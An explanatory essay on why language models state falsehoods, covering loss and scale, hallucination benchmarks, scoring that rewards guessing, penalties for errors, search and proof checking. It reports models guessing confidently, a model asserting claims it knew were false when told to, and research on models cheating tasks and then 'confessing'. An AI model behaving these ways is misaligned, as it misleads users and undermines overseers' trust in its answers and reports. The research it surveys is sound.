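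The scoring method may not explain every sudden jump in test results. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. On some tests, including a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, and this threshold remained under smoother scoring. On trivia questions, scores rose as the loss fell, with no threshold.

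"Truth emerges with scale" is therefore a poor explanation, and it doesn't describe simple factual recall very well either. It doesn't explain what size contributes or predict which facts a model of a given size will get wrong. It also suggests that models become truthful in general beyond some size, but the trivia scores show no such threshold. The storage account is more useful because it could have turned out to be false. It predicts that models learn frequently repeated facts first, and that a better training method helps little with obscure facts unless the model also grows or sees them more often.

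### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can make fewer false statements by knowing more answers or by declining to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The overall index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers it.

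Even in the early results, different models had the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and suggested that its 3 trillion parameters might be the reason. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 per cent. Two larger Claude models had rates of 48 per cent, and the rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's.

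The pattern continued in 2026. arrowtsx (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June, collected these hallucination rates from the same test:

| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | undisclosed | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |

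DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than twice the size of GLM-5.2 and guesses far more often when it doesn't know the answer. The blog post attributes this to training on large amounts of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model to always have an answer. The table can't confirm that explanation, because the models come from different companies and differ in much besides size and data. It does show that a large model can still guess almost every time it doesn't know the answer.

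The leading models of late 2026 have different strengths. Claude Fable 5.2 knows a great deal. It leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version of the test, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and an index of 67. If the index is still calculated as it was originally, Fable 5.2 answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declines about 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 out of 21, or about 57 per cent, which means that when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses more often than it declines.

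Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses much less. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it was the least likely to hallucinate, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives its rate as 4.2 per cent, the lowest of any model that answers at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly, though Voss treats it as the share among all factual questions. Since Carbon answers at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to at most 2.3 per cent of them all.

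Hallucination rates can also mislead by rising when a model makes fewer false statements. Suppose a model answers 40 questions in a hundred correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, is 50 per cent. Its successor answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. The new model makes fewer than half as many false statements, but its rate is 60 per cent because it correctly answers most of the questions the old model declined.

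Factual accuracy has at least two components that scale differently. Knowledge of obscure facts rises fairly predictably with model size, but the tendency to guess varies widely among models that all write coherently.

### The recent fall in pretraining loss

If predicting text well requires knowing the facts behind it, a large fall in loss should bring a large gain in accuracy. Loss has recently fallen a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

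Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures use natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so the faster rate is about 0.22 bits per token each year. Perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

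However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. A model can become much better at predicting code by learning how programmers structure functions and name variables, without learning when any museum opened. The measurement is also open to doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the sample of code was small, that GPT-4o introduced a new way of dividing text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

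Measuring loss on code rather than other text may matter less than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, and found that the three measures were strongly correlated. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in an index of general capability. At a fixed loss, newer models still gained 6.9 points a year on the index, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving. Ivanov did not test factual accuracy separately.

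Loss also doesn't reflect training done after pretraining. thezvi points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he publishes the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the later stage, in which developers teach models to be honest, among other things.

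Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If that is right, a lower loss should raise the number of questions a model could answer but have less effect on how often it guesses at the rest.

None of these analyses reports factual accuracy alongside the recent fall in loss. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who found that trivia scores rose steadily as loss fell, but in much smaller models. Li's results suggest that if OpenAI lowered its loss by building larger models, those models should recall more obscure facts, but if it found better ways to train models of the same size, they may recall hardly any more than before. Testing all thirteen base models in the METR analysis on Li's questions would show whether factual recall has also improved faster since February 2026.

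## Whether truthfulness needs training and checking of its own

Developers use more than text prediction to make chatbots truthful. They reward correct answers, train models to admit ignorance, connect them to search engines and, in mathematics, can check proofs with software. If fluency comes from predicting text but reliable truthfulness also needs these methods, the two look like separate problems. But the methods might only draw out an ability that the model already gained in pretraining. They could make a model that already favours "Canberra" as Australia's capital surer of that answer, but they couldn't draw out a birthday the model has never read.

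### What a guess is worth

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday would average 1/365 of a point by guessing a date and zero by answering "I don't know".

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that develops OpenAI's earlier paper. Nine gave no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades chats out of ten, and under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers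 use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so this scoring can favour guessing even if nobody intends it.

The remedy is to take off points for errors. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner picks. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

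"I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Birthday guess, *p* = 1/365 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.003 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Some exams for people have long done this. The American SAT used to take off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That penalty corresponds to a *t* of 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

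No single confidence threshold for answering suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They therefore want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

### Similar knowledge, different error rates

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 by comparing two of its small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. This test has 4,326 short, deliberately difficult factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, then ran it again, telling the models to make a best guess when unsure.

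| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Repeat | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Repeat | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first in both of the ordinary tests. On the 2025 figures, a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them.

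The last two rows suggest that the models have about the same amount of knowledge and differ mainly in when they answer. GPT-5-mini also tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. When it could choose whether to answer, 43 per cent of its answers were right. When instructed to guess, it answered another 62 per cent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than six percentage points. Assuming that its other answers stayed the same, only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right.

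However, a Hacker News user quoted by InfoQ (2025) pointed out that more than half of the newer model's responses would be "I don't know", and added, "Nobody would use something that did that." This would be a serious objection if people mostly asked questions as hard as SimpleQA's. Even on these questions, GPT-5-mini avoided nearly ten errors for each right answer it gave up. Many users would accept that if they were checking a drug dose, but not if they were playing a quiz.

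A model doesn't need much knowledge to judge when to decline a question. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out how far to trust its answer.

### Guesses and lies

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that language models' errors should be called "shameless guesses" rather than "hallucinations". He imagines a pupil who slept through history and writes an essay crediting Thomas Edison with the cotton gin. Few pupils would do this, because a one-in-a-million chance of a mark isn't worth the embarrassment. A model in training feels no embarrassment, and Alexander says training rewards its correct guesses without punishing the wrong ones. He therefore asks why models ever stop guessing, and answers that companies reduce the habit in post-training.

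The comparison with the pupil fits right-or-wrong tests better than it fits pretraining. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied, pretraining does penalise bad guesses, because it scores a model's probabilities rather than a single chosen token. If a model put nearly all its probability on 10 September for every unknown birthday, its loss would be very high for most of them. Spreading the probability over the year scores better and accurately reflects that the model doesn't know the date. A guess appears only when a program samples one date. Pretraining thus rewards well-judged uncertainty in the probabilities but doesn't teach the model to say it is uncertain, since biographies seldom say "born on a date I don't know".

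Alexander also thinks that a model has some awareness that it is guessing. He cites research in which features associated with deception were active while a model hallucinated, and he planned to call his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends talked him out of it because a model that answers "John Smith" has no better answer to conceal. Another commenter doubted even the awareness, pointing to two brain-imaging studies in which activity differed between true and false memories although people endorsed both equally. A system may therefore be unable to use or report a difference that exists inside it.

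Abbott objects that penalising confident errors makes no sense for systems trained to produce fluent language. If nothing inside a model varied with whether its answers were right, a penalty could make it answer less often but couldn't help it choose which questions to skip. GPT-5-mini chose fairly well, so it had some internal signal that a penalty could use. Abbott is right that pretraining doesn't aim to make models admit ignorance, but developers can give post-training a different goal.

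### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors without training. A model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were then among the strongest. The error rates below are percentages of all questions, calculated from the accuracies and net scores they report.

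| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also took three calls to the model instead of one and lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who adopted it would drop in the rankings on an ordinary leaderboard. The remaining errors were presumably the stable ones, such as naming Sydney both times.

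When a wrong answer lost one point, stating this penalty in the question also raised the models' net scores, even without the check, from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. Nobody had retrained the models in between, so they must already have had some ability to choose which questions not to answer.

That ability was limited. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They still gave far too many wrong answers, even though the instructions indicated that only very confident answers were worth giving. An instruction can make models somewhat more cautious, but these models judged their own correctness too poorly for high stakes.

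A score for single answers can't fully show how uncertain a model is. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes examining how a model spreads its belief over all possible responses, including "I don't know". For example, two models asked for Australia's capital might both give Canberra a probability of 0.6, while one gives the remaining 0.4 to Sydney and the other to "I don't know". An ordinary test would score their top answers equally, but the first model is much more likely to mislead someone if a program samples its answers.

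### When further training brings more errors

Post-training has many aims besides truth, and a newer model isn't always more accurate than its predecessor. OpenAI had an AI grader with web access check its models' answers to thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. As AIgazine reports, errors rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then fell below the original level:

| Model, in its "Thinking" version | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
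|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are far lower than those on SimpleQA because ordinary conversations contain many easy claims. Even so, about one in seventeen GPT-5.2 responses had a major error.

Anthropic's models have similarly varied in how willing they are to guess. According to hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate, 12.1 per cent, on a test in twelve languages whose questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, because it tended to say it was unsure. In contrast, the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, shows that it declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither had access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly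 lower.

The same system card also reports that when a developer's instructions asked Mythos 5.1 to assert something false that it judged fairly harmless, it complied more often than recent Claude models had, even when it knew the claim was false. Neither more knowledge nor better calibration would correct that. If truthfulness means stating only what one has good reason to think true, it requires both accurate information and a disposition to report it, and training can strengthen or weaken that disposition separately.

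Teaching a model new facts can also backfire. In work by Gekhman and colleagues, cited in OpenAI's 2025 paper, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. But according to the same paper, post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a base model copies from its training text. Cleaning up that text would not be enough, because Kalai and colleagues' theorem about birthdays still holds when the text is free of errors and includes many "I don't know" answers.

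OpenAI has also experimented with rewarding honesty separately. Willison (2026) quotes four of its researchers on "confessions", in which a model completes a task and then produces a second output about how it behaved, which is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn another by admitting it. The researchers hypothesise that this will produce maximally honest confessions. The design is based on the assumption that a single reward for doing the task well can work against honesty, so honesty needs its own reward. Someone or something still has to judge whether a confession is true, which is harder for an obscure fact than for a shortcut visible in the model's work.

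### What reasoning and search can add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Such reasoning can correct an error when the model already has the information needed to work out the answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 counted the letters in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out.

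A model can't deduce a person's birthday from other facts, so thinking for longer won't reveal it. Reasoning may help the model notice that it doesn't know the date, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will say so. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question while GPT-5-mini declined more than half. The difference must come from what their developers trained them to do when reasoning doesn't give them the answer.

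Search can supply the missing fact. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three made up an answer, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. A model that has found the guild's website only has to write something that agrees with the text it has just read, and models are good at that. Search turns a question about the world into a question about consistency with a document, so the answer is as reliable as the document. If a page said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model relying on it would repeat the mistake and cite the page as its source.

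OpenAI's paper accepts that search reduces hallucinations, but adds that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Search also does little to prevent miscalculations. Some answers, such as some people's birthdays, aren't in any public source, so even a model with perfect search would sometimes have to say "I don't know".

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, the difference between sounding right and being right is unusually clear. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A fluent writer could list the first forty cases, say that the pattern continues, and convince many readers that the formula always gives primes.

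Lean, the proof language that one of Abbott's correspondents suggested for the syllogism about Socrates, would reject that argument because none of its rules allows a step from forty cases to all cases. An author has to write the theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The program does not check whether the argument resembles other proofs or reads well.

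Language models are now very strong at mathematics. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems. FrontierMath problems have definite final answers that a program can compare with the correct ones, so the test can't detect a faulty argument that reaches the right answer. A proof of a new theorem has no answer key. Another language model could grade the proof, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. If fluent writing can fool a grader, its grades are poor evidence about whether fluency and truth go together.

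Lean can check whether a particular proof is valid, even if nobody has written that proof before. Pretraining provides no such check, and its text contains what mathematicians published, mostly without their failed attempts. A proof checker can label as many failures as a model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem about labelled errors gives a reason why these labels matter.

Lean can't check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation of a statement about subtraction can be provable when the intended statement is false, or the reverse. Lean also accepts its axioms without proof. If someone added the axiom that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Lean would accept every correct deduction from it.

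Lean only checks whether statements follow from one another. In mathematics that is enough for almost every purpose, because mathematicians accept a theorem once it follows from axioms they already accept. Coherence in this strict sense comes closer to truth in mathematics than anywhere else. Success with proofs is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a strict check, but weaker evidence that it will get capitals and birthdays right, because those facts can't be derived from axioms.

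### Added or drawn out

On one reading of this evidence, post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini got nearly the same number of questions right when both had to guess, so GPT-5-mini's lower error rate came from declining to answer more often rather than from knowing more. Models also declined more often, without retraining, when a question stated the penalty for an error. GPT-4's probabilities were better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after, and probes can sometimes recover a better answer from a model's activations than the one the model writes.

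On the other reading, the further signals add something. Stating a high penalty didn't make the four models cautious enough. Search brings in facts a model lacks, and a proof checker rejects arguments the model might have accepted.

The disagreement is less stark when measured in bits. Suppose a base model writes a particular correct 500-token proof once in a thousand attempts, and training on a checker's verdicts makes it write that proof nearly every time. Raising the probability from 1/1,000 to almost 1 takes about 10 bits. A program that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 8,300 bits to write that proof as reliably. Pretraining supplied nearly all of those bits, and the checker supplied the last 10. For an unrecorded birthday, by contrast, pretraining supplies only the knowledge that the answer is a date, and all 8.5 bits needed to pick the right one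 must come from elsewhere.

Researchers could measure this for proofs by letting a base model attempt the same theorems many times and checking every attempt. If correct proofs turn up among its first thousand attempts, later training has mainly made them more frequent. If none turn up in a million attempts but the trained model succeeds regularly, training has probably taught the model something new, though perhaps by combining skills the base model already had.

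Comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini can't show whether training a model to abstain makes it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because the two are separate models that may differ in pretraining as well as post-training. A better experiment would start from one base model and rank its answers by the probabilities it gives them or by a probe's score. It would then train a copy to abstain and test whether the copy's answers are more accurate than the base model's top-ranked answers when both cover the same share of questions. If they are, training has improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones; otherwise, it has only moved the threshold for answering.

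Training the copy on geography and testing it on chemistry would also help show whether it has learned a general sense of its own reliability, which should carry over to the new subject, or only a habit of declining questions about small towns.
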